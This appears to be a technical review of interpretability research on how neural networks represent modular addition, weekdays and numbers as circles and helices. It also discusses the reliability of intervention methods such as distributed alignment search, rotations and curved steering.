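| Turn a by φ and b by −φ | cos u | \|cos(v + φ)\| cos u |

In every row, the extra factor in the Pizza logit is the same for all candidates and never negative. It can shrink the top answer's lead but can't put another answer ahead, so the labels can differ only if the factor is zero, which makes all the Pizza logits tie.

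The margins differ. Rotating the two embeddings in opposite directions is the most useful of the three edits because it leaves every Clock logit unchanged. Rotating both in the same direction is the least useful, since it does not change the Pizza factor. If a equals b, rotating each embedding by 60 degrees in opposite directions should halve the Pizza's margin, and rotating each by 90 degrees should remove it.

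This edit isn't always necessary. When φ is a whole number of steps, turning a forwards and b backwards produces the embeddings of another pair with the same sum, so the experimenter could run that pair through the unedited network and compare the logits. Rotating the average by a half-turn has no such substitute, because no change of inputs moves every pair's average to the opposite point while preserving its length.

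### Gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to sort their networks. The first, distance irrelevance, is the standard deviation of the correct answer's logit among input pairs with the same difference a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. The score is 0 if the logit depends only on the difference, as in an ideal Pizza network. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the standard one 0.85. Typical Pizza networks score below 0.4 and typical Clock networks score above it.

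A high score is less informative than a low one. In an ideal Clock network, the correct answer has the same logit for every pair, so both standard deviations are zero and the measure is undefined. Variation that the Clock formula doesn't explain pushes a real network's score towards 1. Zhong and colleagues unexpectedly found that the standard network's logits varied with a + b, and suggested that the last step of the calculation was imperfect.

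The second measure, gradient symmetricity, is closer to an intervention because it depends on how a logit responds to very small changes in the embeddings. It is the cosine similarity between the logit's gradients with respect to the embeddings of a and b, averaged over 100 random combinations of a, b and c. The constant-attention network scored 99.37 per cent and the standard one 33.36 per cent.

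If a network depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, moving either one has the same effect, so the score is 100 per cent. For the Clock, the gradients of the logit with respect to the two embeddings differ in angle by w(a − b). The average of cos(w(a − b)) over all pairs is zero, so an ideal Clock network should score about zero. The standard network scored 33 per cent, which suggests that even the example Zhong and colleagues chose for the Clock was partly additive.

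The score of 99.37 per cent is also less impressive than it seems, because the design of a network with constant attention almost guarantees a high score. Such a network adds the two embeddings before it does anything nonlinear, apart from one connection that carries only the second number. The measure tests whether the inputs enter as a sum, so it doesn't show that the network then doubles the angle.

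Zhong and colleagues had better evidence for the whole Pizza formula. They kept one circle of the constant-attention network's embeddings and removed the others, an edit they call circle isolation. Accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and the network got no answers right at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. After circle isolation, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the logits, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula. In the standard network, accuracy after the same edit did not depend on a − b.

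Many networks were also trained with attention set between constant and fully adjustable. Those with little adjustable attention mostly scored as Pizza and those with a lot mostly scored as Clock, with a fairly sharp change in between. However, the architecture doesn't completely determine the result. After several attempts, training produced a wide network with fully adjustable attention that scored as Pizza on both measures (0.156 and 0.995).

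Only 34 per cent of their one-layer transformers that reached 100 per cent accuracy on held-out pairs met a strict criterion for circular embeddings. For networks of two to four layers, the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, so rotation in a plane may not be a meaningful test of them.

Zhong and colleagues report no experiment in which they rotated the average, so they did not test the 2φ prediction directly.

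### How the neurons double the angle

Zhong and colleagues had run the MLP on all the inputs and established that it doubles the angle. Yip and colleagues wanted to explain how its weights do this. Their networks had constant attention, and the main example used frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22.

In that network, almost every neuron works at one main frequency. It activates most strongly when the average points in a particular direction, φ, and it affects the logits most strongly at the angle 2φ. The neurons' directions are spread fairly evenly round the circle, so adding up their contributions is approximately the same as calculating an integral:

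∫ ReLU(cos(t − φ)) cos(wc − 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(2t − wc),

taken over a full circle, where t is again the angle of the average. Since 2t equals w(a + b) up to a full turn, the right side is the logit the network needs. The neurons act like the narrow rectangles that students draw under a curve to estimate its area. The exact integral leaves only harmonic 2, so we would expect the weak harmonic 6 in the simpler formula to fade as the neurons cover the circle more evenly.

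Yip and colleagues tested in two ways how closely the neurons' sum approximates the integral. They ran all the inputs and found that the sum differed from the exact integral by 3 to 5 per cent, depending on the frequency. They also derived upper limits on the error from the weights alone, which avoided having to run every input. These limits were loose, between 48 and 70 per cent, but any limit below 100 per cent shows that the explanation accounts for part of what the weights do for every possible input.

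Among 151 networks trained from different random starting points, 100 had the same main frequency at the input and output of every neuron. In 78 of those 100, or about half of all the networks, the output angle also closely followed twice the input angle at every key frequency.

The logits of the main example looked misleadingly like a Clock's. The Clock formula explained 98 per cent of their variance and the Pizza formula only 86 per cent, although a network with constant attention can't use attention to multiply its inputs. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker second frequency in most neurons, usually twice the main one. It adds a term proportional to

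−cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)).

When a and b are nearly opposite on the main circle, the Pizza factor is close to zero and cos(w(a − b)) is close to −1, so the new term favours the right answer where the Pizza fails. If the new term has 0.4 times the strength of the Pizza term, the combined factor varies between 0.4 and about 0.71 instead of between 0 and 1. Zhong and colleagues had found the same kind of compensation and called the extra circles "accompanying pizzas". By the end of training, removing these circles from their network lowered accuracy only from 100 to 99.7 per cent.

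This weakens the case for classifying networks by their logits. A network can average its inputs and double the angle, as the Pizza does, yet have correct-answer logits that vary little with a − b. Rotating the average would be a better test, but the second frequency complicates that too. By the half-angle derivation, the average on a circle of frequency 2w points at w(a + b), which is already the full angle for the main circle. Rotating that plane by φ should therefore rotate its contribution by φ, not 2φ. Giving every plane a half-turn would reverse the sign of the compensating term, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the network was not a Pizza. A test for a neutral half-turn should rotate the main planes but not their doubled partners.

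### One algorithm or two?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same general method. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder alone leaves a set of candidates, called a coset, and only 10 belongs to both sets.

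A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors except 1 and itself, so McCracken and colleagues use approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers close together on one circle. On the frequency-2 weekday circle, for example, Thursday, Monday and Friday are neighbours and form an approximate coset. A neuron at one frequency narrows the answer to such a set, and neurons at other frequencies narrow it in different ways until one answer is favoured over the rest. McCracken and colleagues estimate that the number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus. For one choice of margin and a 50 per cent chance of achieving it, their formula gives ln n frequencies for a modulus n, which is 4.7 for 113 and 4.1 for 59. Nanda and colleagues found five frequencies for 113, and Yip and colleagues found four for 59.

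The account assumes that a first-layer neuron's input, before the ReLU, is the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, both at the same frequency. McCracken and colleagues tested this by replacing each neuron's value with the fitted waves. The edited networks kept 100 per cent accuracy across a wide range of training settings. In deeper transformers, the fits for later layers also needed waves in a + b. McCracken and colleagues also trained networks modulo 66, which has exact cosets, and found that networks of every architecture tended to learn the frequencies that produce those cosets.

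The replacement is a real intervention and good evidence for the form of the first-layer neurons, but it is weaker evidence for a single algorithm. This is because the general method requires only that several circles each narrow down the answer, and McCracken and colleagues accept that very different Clock and Pizza circuits could do this. Predicting the effect of a half-turn still requires knowing which circuit the network contains.

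In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) made the stronger claim that the Clock does not occur naturally in practice. They proved that if the two waves in each neuron have matching phases, the first-layer inputs at one frequency form a disc, which is the set of sums that the Pizza uses. If the phases are independent, the inputs form a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface that keeps the two angles separate. They then downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had used as examples. In both, two dimensions contained more than 99 per cent of the variance at the frequency examined, and the points formed the same kind of disc.

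The researchers repeated the comparison on 703 networks of each type. For each neuron, they recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most. If the phases match, a should equal b in this pair, and the two were close for most neurons in both kinds of transformer. Networks that received the two embeddings side by side, rather than added together, produced a torus. In networks with one to three layers, they also counted the holes in the shapes formed by the activations. A disc has none, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and an enclosed space. In both kinds of transformer, the first-layer activations mostly formed discs.

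The measurements contribute more to this case than the theorem does. The theorem assumes a wave in a plus a wave in b. That sum contains no product of the two waves, so the assumption rules out the Clock's point. The assumption also isn't exact for standard attention, where Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that some neurons also contained a product term.

Their retest of the two measures is harder to reconcile with the claim that the architectures are nearly the same. They calculated gradient symmetricity over all 59³ combinations instead of a sample of 100. Neither measure separated constant from standard attention in every case, but the distributions of gradient symmetricity still differed strongly, with a statistical distance of 0.78, compared with 0.21 for distance irrelevance. In the appendix, they conclude from these scores that both kinds of transformer are far from plain vector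 addition, whereas in the main text they describe the first layers as vector-addition discs. One possible explanation is that attention changes the weights of a and b slightly from pair to pair. The sums would still form a disc, but the network would respond differently to a small change in a's embedding than to the same change in b's.

The Clock and Pizza distinction therefore looks more like a difference of degree than it did in 2023. The disc in Zhong and colleagues' own Clock example is strong evidence against the idea that attention alone computes the full angle. Much of Nanda and colleagues' account still holds, because they found the angle of the sum in the neurons' activations after the ReLU, and a network that doubles a half-angle would also have that angle there. Barez and colleagues still describe these networks in terms of trigonometric identities.

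The later layers may not use a disc even if it contains 99 per cent of the variance. The planted sphere and helix were clearly visible but had almost no effect until their designer changed the training. In the standard transformer, the remaining 1 per cent could include the product terms, which might matter more than their size suggests.

Rotating the disc by a quarter-turn would help to decide this. If the later layers double the disc's angle, a quarter-turn at every main frequency should move the answer halfway round each circle and give the right answer the lowest logit, while a half-turn should change nothing. If the network relies on the product terms, neither turn should have much effect. Neither Zhong and colleagues nor Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report this experiment, so these predictions rest on derivation alone.

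### Groups in which order matters

Researchers have had a similar dispute about networks that combine rearrangements of a list, where the order of two rearrangements can change the result. According to McCracken and colleagues, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues extended the trigonometric account to these networks, proposing that they represent each rearrangement as a matrix and multiply the matrices, much as the Clock combines rotations. Dashiell Stander and colleagues used causal tests to argue against that reading in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024). They concluded that networks trained under the same conditions use cosets, such as all the rearrangements that put a particular item first. Wilson Wu and colleagues later tried to unify the accounts in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024). McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks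 trained on any group will use approximate cosets, but their own experiments covered only modular addition. A single angle can't fully represent a rearrangement, so a test like the ones above would have to apply a matrix in several dimensions instead of a rotation in one plane.

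## Finding the plane by search, and the errors this allows

The bottleneck in Nanda and colleagues' network was easy to locate because the weights from the neurons to the logits acted almost entirely along ten directions. Bottlenecks in large language models are rarely this easy to locate. Llama's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and specifying a plane in it takes 2 × (4,096 − 2) = 8,188 numbers. Experimenters therefore search for the plane, and each search method can go wrong in a different way.

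### Four ways to search

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the activations vary most. Points spread evenly round a circle of radius r have a variance of r²/2 along any direction in its plane, so PCA finds the circle only if no unrelated direction has more variance. Averaging the activations for each day first removes much of the unrelated variation. PCA can still fail if the network stores the day on two circles of equal radius, one for each frequency. The four directions then have the same variance, and PCA may return a plane spanned by one direction from each circle. PCA also doesn't use the network's output, so it can't show whether later layers use the directions it finds.

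A supervised circular probe learns two directions whose coordinates predict the cosine and sine of the day's angle. It can find a small circle that PCA would miss, but the best directions for decoding the day may not be the ones that store it. Suppose one activation contains a weekday signal plus noise, and another contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second activation from the first. An edit along the probe's direction would change both activations by the same amount, although only the first stores the weekday.

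Gradients of the output show which directions the later layers respond to. The runner-up in BlueDot's puzzle used them to find the plane that the network uses. The average gradient isn't enough for a periodic readout. If the readout is cos(mθ), the gradient at each point is tangent to the circle, and when m is 2 or more the gradients average to zero over a full turn. The experimenter should instead look for the two dimensions that contain most of the individual gradients. Even then, the gradients may point in directions along which real inputs never move the activations.

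Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a subspace where swapping activations between inputs produces the answers that a hypothesis predicts. It is the most direct of the four methods. But because DAS chooses the subspace for how well these swaps succeed, a high success rate on the same swaps is not an independent test.

### How DAS works

In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger and colleagues introduced DAS as an alternative to trying candidate locations one by one. For a weekday plane, the steps would be:

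1. Write the hypothesis as a small algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as "find the starting day, then add the number of days". Choose a layer and the number of dimensions to give the variable, here two.
2. Pair up the inputs and use the algorithm to work out the answer that each swap should give. This answer is the counterfactual label.
3. Take an orthogonal matrix, which describes a set of perpendicular axes for the layer, and use it to find the coordinates of the base and source activations along those axes.
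4. Replace the base's first two coordinates with the source's, convert the result back to the original axes and run the rest of the network.
5. Measure how far the output is from the counterfactual label, and adjust the matrix by gradient descent to reduce the difference. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 over many pairs, then test the plane on pairs that played no part in training.

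This matrix is the change of axes described earlier, not a rotation intervention, so the stored day changes only because of the swap.

DAS also doesn't assign angles to the days. If the columns of R are the two directions that span the plane, a swap depends on them only through RRᵀ. Replacing R with RQ, where Q rotates or reflects the axes within the plane, gives RQQᵀRᵀ = RRᵀ, so every swap has the same result. The experimenter still has to find the circle's centre, the angle of each day and the direction in which the days advance. Training doesn't require the seven days to form a circle, so finding one in the plane is additional evidence.

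### The original experiments

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a small network that compared two pairs of objects. The network answered "true" if both pairs matched or neither did. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. When DAS assigned each result eight of the first layer's 16 dimensions, every swap produced the predicted answer. A search over groups of whole neurons reached only 60 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy never exceeded 55 per cent under a rival hypothesis, that the network stores the first object's identity.

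They also searched inside the subspace for the left pair's result to check whether it stored the objects themselves. The best candidate for the first object's identity succeeded in only 51 per cent of swaps, so the network seems to have stored whether the objects matched rather than which objects they were.

The same check had a different outcome in BERT, which the researchers had trained to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, as "in a taxi" implies "in a car". They hypothesised that BERT stores whether one word implies the other, and separately whether the sentence contains a negation. In layer 9, with 256 dimensions for each variable, 100 per cent of swaps succeeded. But the subspace for the relation between the words could be split into parts that stored the two words, and up to 98 per cent of swaps of these parts succeeded. The perfect score therefore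 did not show that BERT had already worked out the relation. Similarly, a subspace that appears to store a + b modulo 7 might only hold a and b.

These scores come from the best of three runs and were measured on the training pairs, so they don't show how well the subspaces would work on new pairs.

As a check, Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to networks with random weights, which performed at chance on the pairs task. In small networks DAS did no better than chance, but its success rate rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. The researchers concluded that DAS can't build entirely new behaviour from random structure. Their results also show, however, that in a wide enough layer the search can find swaps that work even though the network has learned nothing.

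### Swaps that activate a dormant path

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a more specific error, an "interpretability illusion", in which a swap produces the predicted answer through a path that is inactive when the network runs normally.

A simple example is a network that copies its input. It turns a number x into three activations, (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second activation plus the third. The first activation is causally disconnected because it doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always zero but changing it would change the output. Only the third carries x to the output.

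Suppose we swap the value along the direction halfway between the first two activations, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap appears to have replaced the stored input, but the third activation still holds 1. The swap picked up the difference between the two inputs from the disconnected activation and changed the output through the dormant one.

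The same thing can happen with circles, and a rotation would not expose it. Suppose we replace each of the three activations with a plane, so that the layer holds (z, 0, z), where z is a point on a circle. If we turn the activation by δ in the plane halfway between the first two, the dormant plane changes by half the difference between the turned point and z. The output doubles that change and adds z from the third plane, which gives exactly z turned by δ. A full sweep of angles would therefore match the prediction for any periodic function the later layers compute from this output. Setting the mixed plane to zero also moves the output to the centre of the circle, so an ablation would seem to confirm that the network depends on the plane.

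Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but had not seemed to contribute much. Its 3,072 activations pass through a matrix that produces 768 numbers, so changes within a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions don't affect its output.

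The researchers used DAS to find one direction in the MLP and another in the residual stream. They also calculated a gradient direction, the one to which the later heads were most sensitive. They then measured how much of the right name's logit lead over the repeated name each swap removed:

| What the swap replaced | Lead removed | Repeated name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
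| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part the later heads don't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Gradient direction in the residual stream | 111.5% | 45.1% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. Swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer, which would be unexpected if this layer supplied the position signal. In the residual stream, removing the corresponding part of the direction had little influence on the effect. The DAS direction there had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the gradient direction, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

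Testing on held-out pairs didn't reveal the problem, because the MLP direction still worked on sentences with different names, objects, places and templates from those in training. The illusion also appeared in 100-dimensional subspaces. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

This last result supports their view that the illusion is common. When one part of a transformer sends a signal to another through the residual stream, every MLP in between receives it. The MLP's hidden activations will usually vary with the signal along some direction that its output matrix ignores, and changing them along another direction will usually produce the same signal at the output. DAS can combine these two directions even if the MLP plays no part in the task.

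### The reply, and what remains disputed

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They argued that inputs normally cause activations to vary partly along directions that later layers ignore, so a true representation can have a large disconnected part. They applied the test of removing that part to the third activation in the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. A swap from 5 into 1 then gave 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct answer.

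The result of this example depends on the length of the vector used in the test. Removing the disconnected part leaves a vector of length 0.45, and Wu and colleagues used it at that length. Makelov and colleagues define the test as a swap along the direction of the remaining part, which requires a vector of length 1. A calculation from the published weights shows that the output is then 5 for both the third activation and the misleading direction. At the reduced lengths, the misleading direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect, while the third activation keeps only 20 per cent. Vectors of length 1 therefore remove the apparent illusion, which Wu and colleagues expected them to enlarge. The test can't identify the misleading direction in this small network at either length, because the output responds to only one direction. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the output of the MLP has hundreds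 of dimensions.

Wu and colleagues also considered the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Intervening on the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, although the model normally gets 91.6 per cent right. DAS had reached about 85 per cent in their own work on another language model, even on unfamiliar kinds of input, so they read the GPT-2 result as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that several parts of a model often contribute to the same signal, so one direction that removes nearly half the lead is important even if it rarely changes the answer. Their reasoning is sound, as the earlier example with two planes showed.

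The remaining disagreement is about what counts as part of the mechanism. The MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel, in which case swapping one subspace would disturb the balance between them. Makelov and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out, and that their argument treats layers and attention heads as natural units. They think exact cancellation is unlikely, especially because the effect persists with random weights. The conference version of the paper, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), includes Geiger as an author and keeps the term "illusion". It adds that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

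A dormant path may accurately show how a network responds to an edit, but it does not show that the network uses a periodic function to get its answers on ordinary inputs.

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in activation bottlenecks, especially the residual stream, because no earlier layer can send information past the edit at that position in the text. The error can still occur in a bottleneck, since all the information in the copying network also passes through its three activations. It cannot occur in a layer with only two dimensions, because the plane is then the whole layer and a swap reproduces the activation that the source input caused.

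### Maps flexible enough to match any algorithm

DAS uses flat subspaces, but a network might store a variable along a curve or in some more complicated form. One could therefore replace the orthogonal matrix with any reversible function, called an alignment map, that converts the activation to new coordinates. The experimenter would swap some of these coordinates and convert back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with no further limit on the map, one can match almost any network to almost any algorithm.

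The theorem has fairly weak assumptions. Different inputs must produce different activations at each layer, and the later layers must be able to produce every possible output from some activation. The definition of a match also requires the network and the algorithm to give the same answers to ordinary inputs.

A simplified version of the argument shows why this is enough. Suppose the base prompt is a question about the day two days after Monday, and the source prompt is about Thursday. Because every prompt has its own activation, a flexible map can encode "Monday" or "Thursday" in one set of coordinates and "two days after" in another. Swapping the day coordinates combines "Thursday" with "two days after", and the map's inverse can send this combination to any activation that makes the later layers output "Saturday". The map then does the arithmetic, and the network only needs to have a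 different activation for each prompt and be able to output each day.

In the original DAS experiment on pairs of objects, the hypotheses fitted the first layer much better than later ones. This difference disappeared when Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with more powerful maps. Networks with random weights also matched the algorithms, with more than 80 per cent of swaps giving the predicted answer. The researchers then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on the sentences about two names. Their maps reached 100 per cent on untrained models, and also matched the smallest trained models, which cannot do the task. The theorem requires a network to give the right ordinary answers, which untrained networks don't, so flexible maps can mislead even in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

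During training, the map needed for a perfect score became simpler, which suggests that the map's complexity is informative. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in exchange for a higher score.

They say the problem does not arise if the map must be linear. A fixed plane restores much of the test's value, because a linear map cannot look up each prompt separately, but the search is still not safe in every case, as the very wide random networks showed. The 49 weekday prompts can form only 2,401 ordered pairs, while a search for a plane in Llama can adjust 8,188 numbers. The search could adjust 124 numbers in a layer of 64 dimensions and none in a layer of two.

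Even a two-dimensional bottleneck needs a limit on the map, because an unrestricted function could rearrange the points in the plane to match any hypothesis. Before running the intervention, the experimenter should therefore also fix the centre, the frequency and the rule that assigns an angle to each day, so that a rotation by a chosen angle has only one predicted result.

### Activations the network never normally produces

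DAS selects subspaces by whether editing them gives the right answer, but an edit can give the right answer and still create an activation unlike any natural one. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examined three common kinds of edit: moving activations along the average difference between two groups, rebuilding them with sparse autoencoders from a large set of learned directions, and using DAS.

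The researchers compared edited activations with natural ones using earth mover's distance, which measures how far one set of points would have to move to match another. For all three methods, this distance was greater than the distance between two sets of natural activations. This was true even for edits that accurately produced the intended behaviour.

Swapping the values in one plane can easily produce an activation that no ordinary input would. If the network stores the day in two planes and the experimenter swaps only one, the activation encodes Thursday in one plane and Monday in the other. Each plane looks natural alone, so a scatter plot of the edited plane would not reveal the mismatch. The experimenter has to compare the full activation with those from ordinary inputs.

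The distance between an edited activation and natural ones doesn't measure how much the edit distorts the result. In the copying network, a large change to the first activation wouldn't affect the output because no later layer uses it, while a smaller change to the dormant activation would. It is therefore more useful to measure the distance along the directions that affect later layers.

### When a rotation stays on the circle

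A rotation intervention can also leave the natural activations, even if the experimenter has found the right plane and centre. The following cases are derived from geometry:

| How the natural points lie | Where the rotated point lands | A better edit |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced on one circle | On another day after a whole step, otherwise in a gap | Turn by whole steps |
| On an ellipse | Usually off the ellipse, except after a half-turn | Rescale to a circle, turn, then scale back |
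| On circles in two planes | On the circle in the edited plane, but with the old day in the other | Turn both planes coherently |
| On an uneven closed curve | Usually beside the curve | Move along a curve fitted to the points |

The error can be large. On an ellipse with half-lengths of 1.5 and 1, a quarter-turn moves a point from the end of the long axis to 1.5 along the short axis, where natural points reach only 1. With planes at frequencies 1 and 2, turning only the first by one weekday step leaves the point in the second plane 1.56 times its circle's radius from where it should be.

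Keeping the complement unchanged is correct only if the complement does not depend on the angle. Information about unrelated preceding text should stay the same, but a second copy of the day should change to match the rotation. An experimenter can test for a second copy by trying to predict the day from the complement before the edit. If the prediction works, rotating only one plane leaves the activation with two conflicting days, whether or not later layers use the second copy.

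### Following the curve or cutting across it

To reduce these errors, some researchers move activations along a curve fitted to natural points. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives a general formula. A learned function e(x) estimates how far along the curve the activation x lies, and γ(z) gives the point at position z. To move by an amount α, the method calculates

x′ = x + γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x)).

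If the curve is a straight line with direction w, the formula reduces to x + αw. This is ordinary straight-line steering, which adds the same vector to every activation. On a curve that bends, the added vector depends on the starting point.

If γ is a circle, this edit is the same as a rotation only for points on the circle. Take a circle of radius 1 and a point at angle 0 but at a distance of 1.2 from the centre. A 90-degree rotation moves the point to angle 90 and keeps its distance at 1.2, whereas the edit moves it to (0.2, 1), at an angle of 79 degrees and a distance of 1.02. The rotation is better if the extra distance represents something like certainty, which should rotate with the day, but the edit is better if preceding text has shifted every day in the same direction, because it preserves that shift.

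*Curveball Steering* (2026) compared curved and straight edits on artificial data with curvature ranging from 0.1 to 20. The advantage of its curved method increased with curvature, and above 10 its edited points strayed about a third as far from the local surface as those edited along a straight line. So a straight edit can be adequate when the curve is nearly flat. But the comparison measured only where the points landed, not how a network would respond to them.

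In *The World Inside Neural Networks*, the company Goodfire trained a model to predict the next image of a car moving through a valley, then tested how it responded to changes in its activations. The activations for different car positions formed a curve. Moving the activations along this curve moved the car smoothly in the predicted image. Moving them in a straight line between two positions passed through regions where the image became garbled. Some straight lines also crossed another part of the curve, which made the car suddenly appear at the position represented there. This kind of jump can't happen on a flat circle, because a straight line between two points on the circle meets it only at those points.

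To compare paths in language models, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the model's natural output probabilities and measured how far the outputs were from that curve during each edit. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) uses the same measure but learns the activation curve from data without labels. A small distance shows that the outputs resemble natural ones. This result is partly built into the method, because a path through average natural activations should produce fairly natural outputs.

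Wurgaft and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction. They chose a path along the curve of natural outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. The activations they found followed the bend of the original activation curve. This is better evidence that the curve matters to the model's computation, because the search rewarded only the outputs and could in principle have used a dormant path, as DAS did in GPT-2's MLP.

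## Weekdays, months and sums in language models

Engels and colleagues used a probe to find their weekday plane, so they did not choose it for its effect on the model's answers. They could then test whether moving one day's activation to another day's point on the circle changed the answer as predicted. Later work on the same kind of question shows that such a result leaves much unknown about how the model calculates the answer.

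### Editing the weekday and month circles

Besides the 49 weekday prompts described earlier, Engels and colleagues used 144 month prompts, one for each combination of a month and a duration from one to twelve months. An example is "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". They took the day or month with the highest logit as the model's answer.

| Model | Weekdays right, out of 49 | Months right, out of 144 |
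|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

The two larger models achieved only trivial performance on the same kind of problem written as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

Mistral and Llama made different kinds of mistakes. Mistral was exactly one day early in 13 of its 18 wrong weekday answers and one month early in 17 of its 19 wrong month answers. Llama answered Tuesday or Thursday in 18 of its 20 weekday errors, which looks more like a preference for those two names than a near miss.

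Before fitting their circular probe, the researchers reduced the activations at the word for the starting day to their five main directions of variation. Let W be the matrix whose rows are the five directions, P the probe, x̄ the average activation over all prompts and c′ the point for the new day. The edited activation is

x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(c′ − PWx̄).

Here P⁺ is the pseudoinverse of P, which gives the smallest change in the five numbers that moves the probe's output to c′. It accounts for probe directions that are not perpendicular, so the edit avoids the distortion described earlier. The average x̄ replaces everything else at that position, but later layers can still get the duration from the word that states it in the prompt.

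For every prompt, the researchers tried each of the six other days or eleven other months. In the early layers, the circle edit shifted the logits almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt about the other day, which is strong evidence that the circle is enough to convey the day. The circle edit also usually worked better than copying only the five main directions. This comparison is less informative because copying five directions leaves the rest of the original activation in place, including any backup copy of the old day, which the circle edit averages out.

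Editing the word for the starting day lost its effect around layers 15 to 17, because by then the models had copied the day to the last word of the prompt.

A plane fitted to 49 prompts may reflect peculiarities of those prompts, so Engels and colleagues repeated the edit with a plane found another way. They had trained a sparse autoencoder on ordinary text and grouped its learned directions by similarity, and one group in layer 8 of Mistral contained a weekday circle. With this plane, the logit of the original answer minus that of the target averaged −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the ordinary probe, where a negative value means that the target was ahead. When they applied both layer-8 probes to layer 6, the ordinary one had almost no effect (0.03), while the one from the autoencoder's plane still gave −2.32. The autoencoder's plane therefore seems to be more than a good fit to one layer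 and one set of prompts.

The same method found activations in some of the gaps. In Mistral, "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. Gupta and colleagues found the gaps in Llama's ring empty, but they sampled only text ending in the name of a weekday, so their sample could not have included such cases.

Engels and colleagues concluded from the sweep over angles and radii described earlier that Mistral encodes the day in the angle. If so, a map of the model's answers should consist of seven wedges that meet near the centre, and a longer duration should change the wedges' labels but not their positions. Gupta and colleagues later found a compatible pattern in Llama, where the regions of low sensitivity extend outwards from the ring like spokes.

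A network would produce the same wedges if it identified the nearest of the seven days and looked up the answer in a table. The sweep therefore supports the claim that the angle identifies the day, but it gives little evidence about how the network adds the duration. Engels and colleagues found a circle for the answer at the last word in layer 25 of Mistral, after subtracting what they could predict from the day and the duration separately. They suggested that the model might use a Clock or Pizza algorithm in its late layers, but they based this on a regression, which is much weaker evidence than their edits of the starting day.

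### Numbers on a helix

Language models also store ordinary numbers partly as angles, even though these numbers have no natural cycle. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models add two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent of the 10,000 sums right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0 per cent.

They took a Fourier transform of GPT-J's activations for the numbers from 0 to 360 and found strong components with periods of 2, 5 and 10. For numbers below 100, the main direction of variation also increased roughly in a straight line. They combined the two patterns in one formula for the activation of a number a:

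h(a) = C · (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Linear regression determines the matrix C. With a single period, the formula describes a helix, which goes round a circle while advancing along a line. With four periods, it describes four circles that share one line. The number 17, for example, is at 180 degrees on the circle of period 2, 144 on that of period 5, 252 on that of period 10 and 61 on that of period 100. Whole numbers occupy only two opposite points on the period-2 circle, one for even numbers and one for odd. Kantamneni and Tegmark included the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10.

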